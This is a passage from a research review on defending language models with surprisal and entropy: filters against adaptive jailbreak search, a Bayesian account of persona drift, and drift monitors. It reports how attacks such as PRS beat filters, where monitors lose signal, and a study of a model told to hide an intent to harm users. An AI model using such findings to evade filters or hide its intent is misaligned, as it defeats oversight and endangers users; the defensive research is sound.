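Evading the entropy test may nevertheless be difficult. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from without losing fluency. If fluent attacks depend on that freedom, attacks that keep entropy low should be harder to find. Perplexity filters were hard to evade in 2023 for a similar reason, because attackers struggled to find prompts that were both fluent and effective, but stronger search methods later overcame much of that difficulty. Only an adaptive test can show whether such methods would also overcome the entropy test.

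### The attacker's costs and choices

Defenders can reply that a filter is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if a determined attacker can eventually beat it. Jain and colleagues propose measuring attackers' strength by how much computation they can use, because searching for a jailbreak takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier.

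The experiment on Llama 2 7B partly supports this. With the neural windowed filter in place, the attack needed nearly seven times as much computation and succeeded less often. But the median attack still took only about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly ten minutes on a graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Attackers can also reuse attacks found on one model against others. Boreiko and colleagues tested their adapted attacks on other models, including GPT models, and the success rate stayed high on most of them, regardless of the filter threshold used to generate the attacks. They also warn that a filter can look more secure than it is when finding attacks takes a lot of compute, because researchers with limited budgets give up before they find the ones that work.

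A filter leaves attackers fewer methods to choose from, at least if they do not adapt. The next table gives each attack's average success rate over ten models and 300 harmful requests, first without a filter and then in a version adapted to the bigram filter.

| Attack | Readable by design | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
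| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all PRS and GCG attacks in their original form. An attacker who didn't know about the filter would have only the readable methods left, and their average success rate was at most 22 per cent. When the attacker adapted PRS to the filter, the filter lowered the average success rate by only seven percentage points.

How much the narrower choice matters also depends on the protected model. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 public jailbreak prompts without any filter. For models like these, a filter that removes improbable text would block much of what an uninformed attacker could still try. But Granite 4.1 30B complied with 56 of the prompts and Phi-4 14B with 24. An attacker could break those two models with prompts copied from a forum and would have no reason to run a search.

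Jain and colleagues suggest that alarms could help a service identify malicious users even when the filter does not block the message. This would work best against people who experiment on the service itself, since an attacker who develops the attack on a private copy of an open model triggers no alarms until they send the finished version to the service.

### What an adaptive evaluation should report

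Detection rates on unadapted attacks can give an operator far too much confidence in a filter. With Mura and colleagues' filter, the SAA attack succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time on Vicuna-13B. PRS is essentially the same attack under another name, and a version adapted to the bigram filter succeeded 95 per cent of the time on that model, compared with 98 per cent without a filter. The bigram filter was more lenient than Mura and colleagues' filter, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

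An adequate evaluation would report all of the following for the same detector and threshold:

- what the attackers knew, with separate results for no knowledge, knowledge of the method and full knowledge
- the share of attempts that both passed the detector and produced a harmful answer, alongside the share that succeeded without the detector
- the false-positive rate on text like the service's own traffic, by language
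- how much computation the attackers used, and whether success was still rising when they stopped
- results for several kinds of attack, including plain requests and jailbreaks written by people

The second item needs a joint count because separate pass and success rates do not show how often the same attempt passed the filter and succeeded. Boreiko and colleagues come closest to this standard. They adapted five attacks, counted only successes that passed the filter, and reported both the computation and the effect of a stricter threshold. But they calibrated the filter on general text, not on a live service's messages.

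Attack success rates also depend on how researchers decide that an answer is harmful, and most use an automatic judge. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and tested six automatic judges against those labels. The judges missed between 6 and 52 per cent of the real jailbreaks. The judge used for their main results missed 18 per cent, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than those in the tables.

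Pratap and colleagues add that researchers should write down the assumption behind a defence and predict how it would fail before they look at the data. They also recommend testing at least one attack that runs over several turns, because single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of their six models.

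## What surprisal says about which persona is speaking

The detectors described so far look for improbable stretches of text, mostly in user messages. Persona drift appears in the model's own replies, which can be fluent throughout. Surprisal can still help identify the speaker, because two personas answering the same question would tend to choose different words. Each word is weak evidence, but probability theory gives a rule for combining the evidence from many words.

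### A model as a mixture of characters

A language model first learns to continue text by many kinds of author, from novelists to forum users. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model has already learned. One piece of evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, as if the training had selected a different sort of character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

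An earlier paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), expresses a similar idea mathematically. It treats the model as a weighted mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components, with weights that shift depending on the text in the context.

Take a mixture of only two characters, the Assistant (A) and a mystic (P), and let w be the mystic's starting weight. The probability that the model gives to a text x is then

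M(x) = (1 − w) × A(x) + w × P(x)

By Bayes' rule, each character's weight after the text is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to the text. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights gives

log-odds of P over A after n tokens = ln [w / (1 − w)] + Σ [s_A(t) − s_P(t)]

where s_A(t) is the surprisal of token t under the Assistant and s_P(t) is its surprisal under the mystic. Every token adds the difference between its two surprisals. The difference is positive if the mystic was more likely to use that token and negative if the Assistant was.

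Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the Assistant, so the log-odds of the mystic are −4.6. Each token that is about 10.5 per cent more probable under the mystic adds 0.1 nats. After about 46 such tokens the odds are even, and after 46 more they are 99 to 1 in favour of the mystic. If each token is instead ten times more probable under the mystic, two are enough to reach even odds.

When the mystic is writing, the average evidence per token for the mystic over the Assistant is the KL divergence of the Assistant's distribution from the mystic's. Individual tokens vary widely around this average, and some favor the Assistant.

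### Why the reference must stay fixed

The same example shows what happens to surprisal during the change. Suppose each of the mystic's tokens has a surprisal of 2.0 nats under the mystic and 2.1 nats under the Assistant. In the table, "live surprisal" is the surprisal of the next token under the mixture, with its weights updated on the text so far.

| Mystical tokens so far | Weight of the mystic | Live surprisal | Surprisal under the Assistant | Gap |
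|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| 23 | 9% | 2.09 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| 46 | 50% | 2.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 69 | 91% | 2.01 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| 92 | 99% | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.10 |

Live surprisal falls as the persona change completes, so a monitor that flags high surprisal would miss it. The gap between live surprisal and surprisal under the Assistant's distribution grows, but only because the Assistant's distribution stays the same.

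No operator can extract a pure Assistant distribution from a model to use as the reference. The nearest substitute, the same model with only its original instructions, is itself a mixture, and its weights also shift while it processes the text. From the formula for M(x), the model can never give a text less than w times the probability that the mystic gives it. The total surprisal under the reference therefore exceeds the total under the mystic by at most

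ln(1/w)

For w = 0.01, this limit is 4.6 nats, however long the text is. In the example, the first 46 tokens account for 3.9 of those nats. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, the average gap would be less than 0.005 nats per token, which no monitor could distinguish from ordinary variation.

The monitor therefore has to do more than keep the prompt fixed. It also has to start the reference afresh for each reply, so that earlier mystical replies do not shift it, and add up the differences over many replies. It should count the opening of each reply most heavily. The limit is higher for a much rarer persona, and a starting weight of one in a million raises it to 13.8 nats per reply.

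### Entropy in the Assistant's role

Entropy measures how predictable a model's replies are under its own distribution. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models converse with a small Qwen model that played the user, starting from 30 open-ended topics. They computed each chat model's entropy at every token of both speakers' turns. All five had clearly lower entropy in the Assistant's turns than in the user's.

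Llama 3.1 70B's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 0.02 nats means the next token is almost certain. For example, one token might have a probability of 0.997 and one other token the remaining 0.003.

The web pages differ from the replies in several ways, including their author, subject and lack of chat formatting, so G. and Lindsey ran a more controlled test. They collected answers to the same 20 questions from Llama and four other large chat models, then gave Llama every answer as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and lowest overall when those answers were in the Assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, which lacks the chat training, did not show lower entropy on its own text, and its entropy varied only modestly with the format.

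Llama's answers might simply have been easier to predict than the other models' answers. In a test of this possibility, each of the five models processed every model's answers, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

The effect depends on model size and training. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also traced it through published versions of OLMo 3 32B from several stages of training. The base version showed no effect. After training on example answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text only in the Assistant's turn. The next stage, which trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, extended this to the other two formats. This signal seems to require a large chat model, whereas a scorer as small as GPT-2 can detect a gibberish suffix.

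Changing the persona produced the result most relevant to drift. Researchers instructed Llama to write text as each of eight personas, then measured its entropy on every text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the persona that wrote the text matched the one in the instructions, as the mixture account predicts for a model that has fully changed character. Among those matched pairs, it was lowest for the default Assistant. Live entropy might therefore stay slightly raised after a complete change of persona, but the experiment did not test whether such a small increase could trigger an alarm.

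Other causes of rising and falling entropy would complicate such an alarm. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but wrote the first few words of the answer themselves, on a topic they chose. In all eight subject areas tested, entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the request itself named that topic, even though the character had not changed. In another experiment, the base model's entropy fell steadily over a text when it sampled mostly high-probability tokens, with no persona involved.

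The questions in these tests were simple, and G. and Lindsey did not study agents, whose contexts mix their own earlier output with web pages, files and the output of other programs. An entropy baseline from plain conversation might not hold for agents.

### Twenty-two personas

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) extended this work by testing which texts the model would recognise as its own. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The same model, under its default Assistant persona, was then shown each summary and asked whether it or someone else wrote it. The Assistant's claim rate is the probability it gave to the answer "Me". In a smaller panel of ten personas, this rate ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate.

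G. compared the claim rate with three other measures of how far each persona is from the Assistant:

- The entropy gap is the model's average entropy on a persona's summaries under the Assistant, minus its entropy on them under that persona.
- The log-likelihood ratio is the total surprisal of a persona's text under the Assistant minus its total surprisal under that persona. This is the same sum as in the log-odds formula.
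- The activation distance is the distance between the model's average internal states under the two personas, at layer 5 of 80.

| Pair of measures | Correlation across 22 personas |
|---|---|
| Entropy gap and claim rate | −0.81 |
| Activation distance and claim rate | −0.88 |
| Activation distance and log-likelihood ratio | +0.73 |
| Activation distance and entropy gap | +0.66 |

The third row is the most useful for a monitor. Lu and colleagues tracked drift through internal states, which requires access to the model's internals, whereas a log-likelihood ratio needs only token probabilities. The correlation suggests that the ratio captures part of the same difference between personas. But with only 22 personas, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.88. The correlation was also strongest at layer 5 and was as low as 0.58 at other layers.

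The log-likelihood ratio was near zero for the librarian and the professor and large for the pirate and the dragon. It therefore measures how differently a persona writes from the Assistant, not necessarily how dangerous the persona is. A surprisal monitor would be much more likely to flag a harmless pirate than a manipulative adviser who kept the Assistant's calm and helpful tone.

A small gap does not prove that the Assistant wrote a text, either. The Assistant's probability of claiming a summary as its own was 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written, and about the same for summaries written by the base model.

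### Role-played replies under a plain prompt

An appendix to the same paper describes a direct test of the mixture account. G. had Llama 3.1 70B play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and asked each character what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. The surprisal of each reply was computed twice, once under the role's instructions and once under instructions that described only a helpful assistant.

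Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt than under the matching one. By token 80 the ratio was much smaller. G. interprets the shrinking gap as a Bayesian update. Under the assistant prompt, nearly all the probability is initially on the Assistant persona, and each piece of pirate talk shifts some of it to the pirate until the pirate's words become predictable.

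We would also expect this from the ln(1/w) limit, but the test is very small. It covers one question and three theatrical roles, and it doesn't measure how much the results would vary across other questions or other samples of the same reply.

The curves also show running averages from the first token, which makes it hard to tell when the updating stops. Suppose the assistant prompt adds 3 nats to each of the first ten tokens and nothing after that. The gap between the running averages would be 3 nats at token 10, 1.5 at token 20 and still about 0.4 at token 80, even though the updating stopped 70 tokens earlier.

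Another possible explanation is that the pirate captain starts with a salty greeting and then talks about stars in fairly ordinary words. The later text would then be less distinctive, which would shrink the gap even if the model's weights never changed. Scoring the second half of each reply without the first would separate the two explanations. If the gap reappeared, the opening must have made the second half predictable.

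The first tokens also had oddly high surprisal, between 15 and 22 nats under both prompts. G. attributes this to the many ways a reply can begin, but even a uniform choice among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give each one a surprisal of only 11.8 nats. A higher value under the prompt that produced the reply suggests that the scoring format differed slightly from the generation format. Such an error would affect both curves, so it probably does not explain the gap between them.

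### What the reference should contain

A monitor that removes the earlier conversation from the reference also removes the topic. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Four models wrote one- or two-sentence summaries of 8,192 BBC news articles, and the researchers used perplexity under each model to distinguish its summaries from those written by people. They computed perplexity once with the original request and article in the context and once for the summary alone.

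| Model | AUROC with the request | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.997 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.994 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.971 | 0.523 |

When the article is in the model's context, the model's own summary is close to what it would write again, unlike the human one. Without the article, the names and events in both summaries are hard to predict, and this outweighs the difference in style. Ministral even assigned lower surprisal to the human summaries than to its own, perhaps because some of them were in its training data.

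The reference for a persona monitor must therefore include the user's request but exclude the text that changed the persona. In real conversations, the same messages often contain both.

Comparing an answer's surprisal in two contexts that differ only in the assistant they describe cancels out much of the effect of topic, because the question is the same in both. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this with a base model, Olmo 3 7B. Each context gives a short description of an assistant, followed by the user's question. The score is the difference in the answer's surprisal between the two contexts.

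The chat version of the same model wrote the answers, which dealt with 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. In one condition, its instructions said that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. In another, it had no such instructions. Filters removed any answer that revealed the secret, and the rest looked like ordinary advice.

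The score of a single answer separated the two conditions only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62, but adding up the scores of 30 answers raised it to 0.94. This is close to the improvement expected if the scores are independent and roughly normal. The difference between the totals then grows 30-fold while their random spread grows by √30, which would raise the AUROC from 0.62 to about 0.95. Asking a model to judge the same answers worked much worse, even over 30 of them, with an AUROC of 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for the model that had written them.

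This is the best evidence so far that surprisal can reveal something about a speaker that the meaning of the text does not. It does not show that surprisal detects harm, because the model with the secret was no more harmful than the other model, even on questions that gave it an opportunity to cause harm. The secret also came from fixed instructions rather than from a conversation that gradually changed the model.

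The choice of scorer made a large difference. When the chat model scored the answers with the real instructions in its context, one answer was enough for an AUROC of 0.97. An operator monitoring its own model is closer to this situation than an outsider with a base model is, because the operator has the exact conversation that produced each reply. But comparing that conversation with the original prompt brings back the topic problem, which the paired descriptions avoid.

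Amram also tried scoring each answer with the other answers in the context, but this worked worse than scoring each answer alone and adding up the scores. This result is consistent with the limit on how much evidence a reference can supply once it has adapted to a persona.

The descriptions have to be specific. One that mentioned an unspecified hidden intention separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.95 over 30 answers, but it scored 1.00 on a model whose instructions only told it to love owls and show it. The score seems to reflect unusual instructions of some kind. A description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant doesn't work as a candidate either, because the base model gives any chat model's text the highest likelihood under that description, so the ordinary model's description had to be neutral.

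### From nats to odds

In the log-odds formula, one nat of surprisal difference is one nat of evidence. Amram's scores typically provided only about 0.3 nats of evidence per nat. At that rate, the worked example would take about 153 tokens instead of 46. For the secretly harmful model, the rate was only 0.19, so it would take about 240.

The discount arises because the two descriptions only approximate the distributions that produced the answers. Scores from the chat model with the real instructions needed little correction. Amram could correct the base model's scores by having the monitored model answer under each candidate persona and fitting the discount to those answers. But corrections fitted to another model or another pair of personas were often badly wrong, and one gave worse predictions than a coin toss. An operator would therefore have to calibrate the monitor for each model and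 each persona of interest, and could not calibrate it for a persona nobody had thought of.

Evidence from a long context may also count for less as it accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same style. They modelled the log-odds as a starting value plus evidence that grows as

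γ × N^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples, and γ and α are constants fitted to the data. With α at zero, every example would count equally, as in the simple formula. With α above zero, later examples add less. If the evidence in the worked example grew as n^0.8 instead of n, even odds would take about 120 tokens.

The fitted formula predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples needed to make the persona more likely than the default with a correlation of 0.97. In both the formula and the data, behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly when the persona and the default are about equally likely, then slowly again. A persona monitor might therefore give little warning before an apparently stable model changes. But the experiment used yes-or-no questions and examples that all pointed to one persona, so behaviour may change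 less abruptly in conversations with mixed evidence.

### Limits of the Bayesian reading

Low entropy on a passage does not show that the model wrote it, because models also have low entropy on text they have memorised. Llama's entropy is very low on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet when G. asked about them, the model almost never claimed to have written them, so it must use some other cue to identify them as someone else's. Memorised text is mostly uninformative for a monitor that compares two personas, since both can predict it well. A monitor that tracks only live entropy could misclassify a long quotation as a settled persona.

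The entropy gap also fails to generalise from the Assistant to other pairs of personas. G. repeated the authorship question with the model playing each of the 22 personas. For any pair, the gap naturally becomes the entropy of a text under the persona being asked minus its entropy under the persona that wrote it. This predicted the answers of personas that resemble the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor and −0.76 for the librarian, but had almost no predictive value for the pirate, the dragon and other distinctive characters. Their answers were also asymmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30.

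For the distinctive personas, it worked better to take the entropy of the text under the Assistant and subtract its entropy under the persona being asked, regardless of who wrote the text. G. tried replacing the Assistant with each of 22 other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 references.

G. suggests that the model implicitly runs a likelihood-ratio test in which the Assistant is always the alternative author, because the Assistant is the one character the model can refer to while playing any other. The paper calls this idea speculative and does not test it directly. A monitor does not depend on this idea, because an operator can compute the log-likelihood ratio for any two prompts without asking the model who wrote the text.

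A model's report of whether it has changed may even come from a process that doesn't rely on surprisal. G. and Lindsey found that Llama could often report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They could reverse these reports by altering the model's internal states, and the alteration worked just as well after they removed the part of it that represents entropy and surprisal. A model's own report of whether it has changed is therefore a poor check on a surprisal monitor.

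Evidence from inside the model gives some support to the mixture account. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which statements typical of one of three personas accumulate in the context. As they do, the model's internal state moves towards a direction associated with that persona, and that direction's share averages 0.96 by the end. However, nobody knows what weights a trained model gives its personas at the start, so researchers can't check whether the state moves exactly as Bayes' rule requires. For the same reason, the odds of 99 to 1 in the worked example are only an illustration.

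Other evidence counts against an exact mixture of personas. If a model followed Bayes' rule, its own sampled tokens would not change the personas' weights on average, because it samples tokens with the same probabilities it assigns them. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a closely related requirement, the martingale property, on data whose order carries no information. It found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning predicts.

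If a model were an exact mixture of personas, consistent drift towards one persona would have to start with text from someone else, usually the user. A real model's own replies could also push the persona further in one direction, so drift might continue after the user stops steering the conversation.

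## Following persona drift across a conversation

Persona drift develops over many replies, often without an attacker, so a monitor has to compare text from different points in the same conversation.

An operator could follow persona drift across a conversation by combining a fixed reference, excess surprisal and a running total. The design below is an untested illustration.

### A score for each turn

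The monitor first scores the tokens of reply i under the reference, which contains the model's original instructions and the user's latest message but none of the earlier conversation. Their average surprisal is R(i). The average surprisal of the same tokens in the live conversation is L(i), and the gap between the two is the reply's excess surprisal per token:

E(i) = R(i) − L(i)

Subtracting L(i) removes surprisal that is unrelated to the earlier conversation. For example, an answer full of rare chemical names has high surprisal in both contexts, so the names have little effect on the gap.

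The monitor then averages the gap over the opening turns to get a baseline. It sums later deviations from that baseline with CUSUM, which subtracts the slack once per turn.

Here is an example with invented values in nats per token and a slack of 0.03:

| Turn | Reference surprisal R | Live surprisal L | Gap E | Gap minus baseline | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | | |
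| 2 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.10 | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | | |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

At turn 1 there is no earlier conversation to remove, so the two contexts are identical and the gap is always zero. The baseline is therefore the average of turns 2 and 3, 0.12. With a threshold of 0.15, the alarm comes at turn 6. As in the mystic example, live surprisal falls while the gap grows.

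Differences this small are easily lost in noise. If the gap for a single token has a standard deviation of 1 nat and tokens are independent, the average gap over a 25-token reply has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, which is larger than any deviation in the table. For a 400-token reply, it is 0.05 nats. A monitor could give long replies more weight by summing surprisal over tokens instead of averaging it, as in the log-odds account of persona evidence.

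Ordinary references to earlier turns also widen the gap. Suppose the user mentions in turn 2 that their dog is called Biscuit, and the sixth reply uses the name once. Without the earlier conversation, the name might have a probability of one in 100,000, which is a surprisal of 11.5 nats. In the live context, its surprisal is close to zero. In a 100-token reply, the name therefore adds about 0.12 nats per token to the gap, two thirds of the deviation that set off the alarm.

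### Surprisal in ordinary conversation

Linguists have long studied how surprisal varies in ordinary text, mostly to test whether people spread information evenly over what they say. Their results suggest how a surprisal monitor might behave when there is no drift.

Surprisal varies widely from moment to moment. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to measure surprisal in recorded English conversations. Over stretches of twelve words, speakers averaged 4.04 bits (2.8 nats) per word, but more than a tenth of words carried less than half a bit. The information rate averaged 13.2 bits per second with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so speech one standard deviation above the average carries more than twice as much information per second as speech one standard deviation below it.

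Some of this variation follows the structure of a text. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) found that in English and Spanish documents, a token's place in the hierarchy of clauses, sentences and paragraphs helps to predict its surprisal. A follow-up on six languages, *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025), found that in German, the average surprisal of the first token after a paragraph break was about five times that of the last token before it. This is probably because a new paragraph often introduces people, objects or topics that the earlier text does little to predict.

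However, this structure explains only a little of the variation in surprisal. The follow-up started from a statistical model that included each token's length, the previous token's surprisal and whether a boundary was near. Adding wave-like patterns that repeat with every clause-like unit lowered the mean squared error by 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the language.

Repetition lowers surprisal over time. In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) measured surprisal in transcripts of British conversations, using a version of GPT-2 that kept learning from each conversation as it read. Surprisal fell over the conversations, by far most steeply in the first ten utterances. They link this fall to phrases that speakers reuse, such as "I think it's", which carried about 2 bits less per word than other word sequences.

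The opposite trend appears when the scorer works without access to the earlier conversation. Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, scored each sentence on its own, predicting each word from only the two before it. In more than 2,400 conversations from two collections, average surprisal rose as the conversation went on. The usual explanation is that speakers increasingly rely on what they have already said, so later sentences are harder to predict out of context.

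These two trends are a serious problem for the turn score. R resembles Xu and Reitter's measure, because the reference lacks the earlier conversation, and L resembles the one used by Giulianelli and colleagues. If chatbot conversations behave like human ones, R will tend to rise and L to fall, so the gap will widen even if the persona stays the same. Using the opening turns as a baseline makes this worse, because L falls fastest just after the conversation begins.

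A change of topic should narrow the gap for a while. Surprisal within the live context jumps because the earlier text no longer helps much in predicting what comes next. Xu and Reitter found that out-of-context surprisal drops at topic boundaries. A new topic could therefore lower the running total in the middle of a real drift.

Surprisal also varied with who opened the topic. That speaker's surprisal started high and then fell or stayed level, while the other speaker's started low and rose. In a chat the user usually chooses the topic, so a model that begins to suggest its own topics could get different scores for that reason alone.

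The scorer's context also affects the size of the jumps. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) reports the average difference in surprisal between the last word of one German sentence and the first word of the next. It was 18.4 when the scorer saw each sentence alone and 4.4 when it also saw the preceding text. A reference that leaves out the earlier turns may therefore exaggerate the surprisal at the start of each reply.

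Ignoring the first few tokens of every reply would remove these jumps, but the monitor would also lose much of its signal. When Llama's role-played replies were scored under a plain assistant prompt, the evidence of a different persona was concentrated in those tokens.

A better correction would subtract the gap's normal growth. The operator could average the gap at each turn from the second onward across harmless conversations, then subtract that average from the gap at the same turn in each new conversation. The average would not fit every conversation, since a long story refers back to earlier turns far more than a series of unrelated questions does.

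All these measurements are of human language, which is far less predictable than chat models' own replies. The effects may go in the same direction in chatbots, but their sizes will probably differ.

### A divergence that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured a closely related quantity turn by turn. They compared a test model's next-token distribution q with the distribution p of a reference model, GPT-4.1:

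D(t) = KL(q‖p) at turn t

This is the average excess surprisal that the test model's text would have under GPT-4.1. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 because it follows instructions well, and gave it the user's original goal and the entire conversation so far.

The model stays fixed, but its context grows with the conversation. This largely solves the problem of topic, because the dog's name is in both models' contexts. But it can also hide drift, since the divergence would not change if an emotional conversation drew both models out of character in the same way. Llama and GPT-4.1 also divide text into different tokens, so the result depends on how the two vocabularies are matched.

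In one eight-turn task, the models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the other, based on the τ-bench benchmark, the test models played customers who wanted to change an order or a flight. In both, "drift" meant straying from a goal or an instruction, which is related to losing a persona but not the same.

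Divergence did not keep growing in either task. To describe this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above the equilibrium, −a/b, and rise when it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. From a divergence of 25, the line predicts a fall of 6.6 at the next turn, and from 15 it predicts a rise of 7.7.

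They then repeated the conversations with reminders of the original goal or constraints at set turns.

| Model | Slope b, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Slope b, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |

The paper's main example of controlling drift is the fall from 20.4 to 17.6, but the larger Llama's equilibrium rose slightly with reminders.

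Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards its goal, but pure noise would produce the same pattern. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw with an average of 15. After a turn at 20, the divergence will fall by 5 on average, and after a turn at 12 it will rise by 3 on average. The slope is −1 and the "equilibrium" is the average of the draws, although nothing is pulling the model back.

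The slope of −2.44 is even stranger, because it implies that the equilibrium is unstable. A deviation of 1 above the equilibrium would be followed by one of 1.44 below it, then 2.07 above it, and so on. The fits probably rest on only seven points each, since eight turns give seven changes and the rank correlations in the paper are all values that seven points can produce.

The finding that divergence stays bounded does not depend on the fitted line, and results on τ-bench give it some support. Average divergence there was between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three test models and changed little from early to late turns. Reminders lowered divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised the ratings another model gave the replies by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. These figures are averages over whole conversations, so they do not show whether the turns with the highest divergence also had the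 worst replies.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found a similar settling when models debated controversial topics with copies of themselves for up to 20 turns. Ko and Geiping converted each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each model's final replies tended to fall in a region of their own. The separation score they report is weak evidence for this. Every model scored above 1, but the score cannot fall below 1, and two groups drawn from the same region would score about 2, which equals or exceeds the scores of four of the eight models. Better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions.

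Bounded drift affects any alarm based on a running total. In the six-turn example, if the gap rises to 0.17 and stays there, each turn adds 0.02 to the total, and the alarm goes off after eight turns, long after the persona stopped changing. If the gap settles at 0.14, the total never grows, so the alarm never goes off.

The slack therefore determines how much permanent drift the operator tolerates, and the threshold mostly determines how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. Updating the baseline during the conversation would stop the total from growing once the drift levels off, but a harmful persona would eventually count as normal.

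### Other measures of drift

Researchers have measured persona drift in several ways that do not use surprisal, and any of these could be used to check a surprisal monitor.

Lu and colleagues compute their Assistant Axis from a model's internal activations. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the difference between the default Assistant's average and the average over the roles. To follow a conversation, they project the activations for each reply's tokens onto this axis and average the results. Using this score, they found that emotional and philosophical conversations cause drift, while coding conversations mostly do not.

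Unlike most other measures, the axis has been tested causally. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities, and holding them within a normal range reduced harmful replies. But the main directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies, and a surprisal monitor also has to separate these from persona.

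Behavioural studies evaluate the text itself. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models eight fictional personas, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each conversation, they tested how well the model still played its part, followed instructions and refused unsafe requests.

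The personas faded towards the models' default behaviour, especially when users asked for help with tasks instead of interviewing the character. The number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the default model's fell by 41 per cent. Larger models held their personas better but still lost some of them. These conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in the WildChat collection.

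*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found the same drift towards the default in sarcastic and cold personas across 100 turns. The cold persona became warmer and more human-like on all three models tested. The sarcastic one softened, with the smallest change on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A persona that fades towards the default assistant and one that drifts away from it would look alike in the turn score, because the live replies no longer match the original instructions. Also scoring the replies under plain assistant instructions could distinguish the two. As a pirate persona fades, its replies become less probable under the pirate instructions but more probable under the assistant ones. Replies from a pirate that is turning into a mystic need not become more probable under the assistant instructions.

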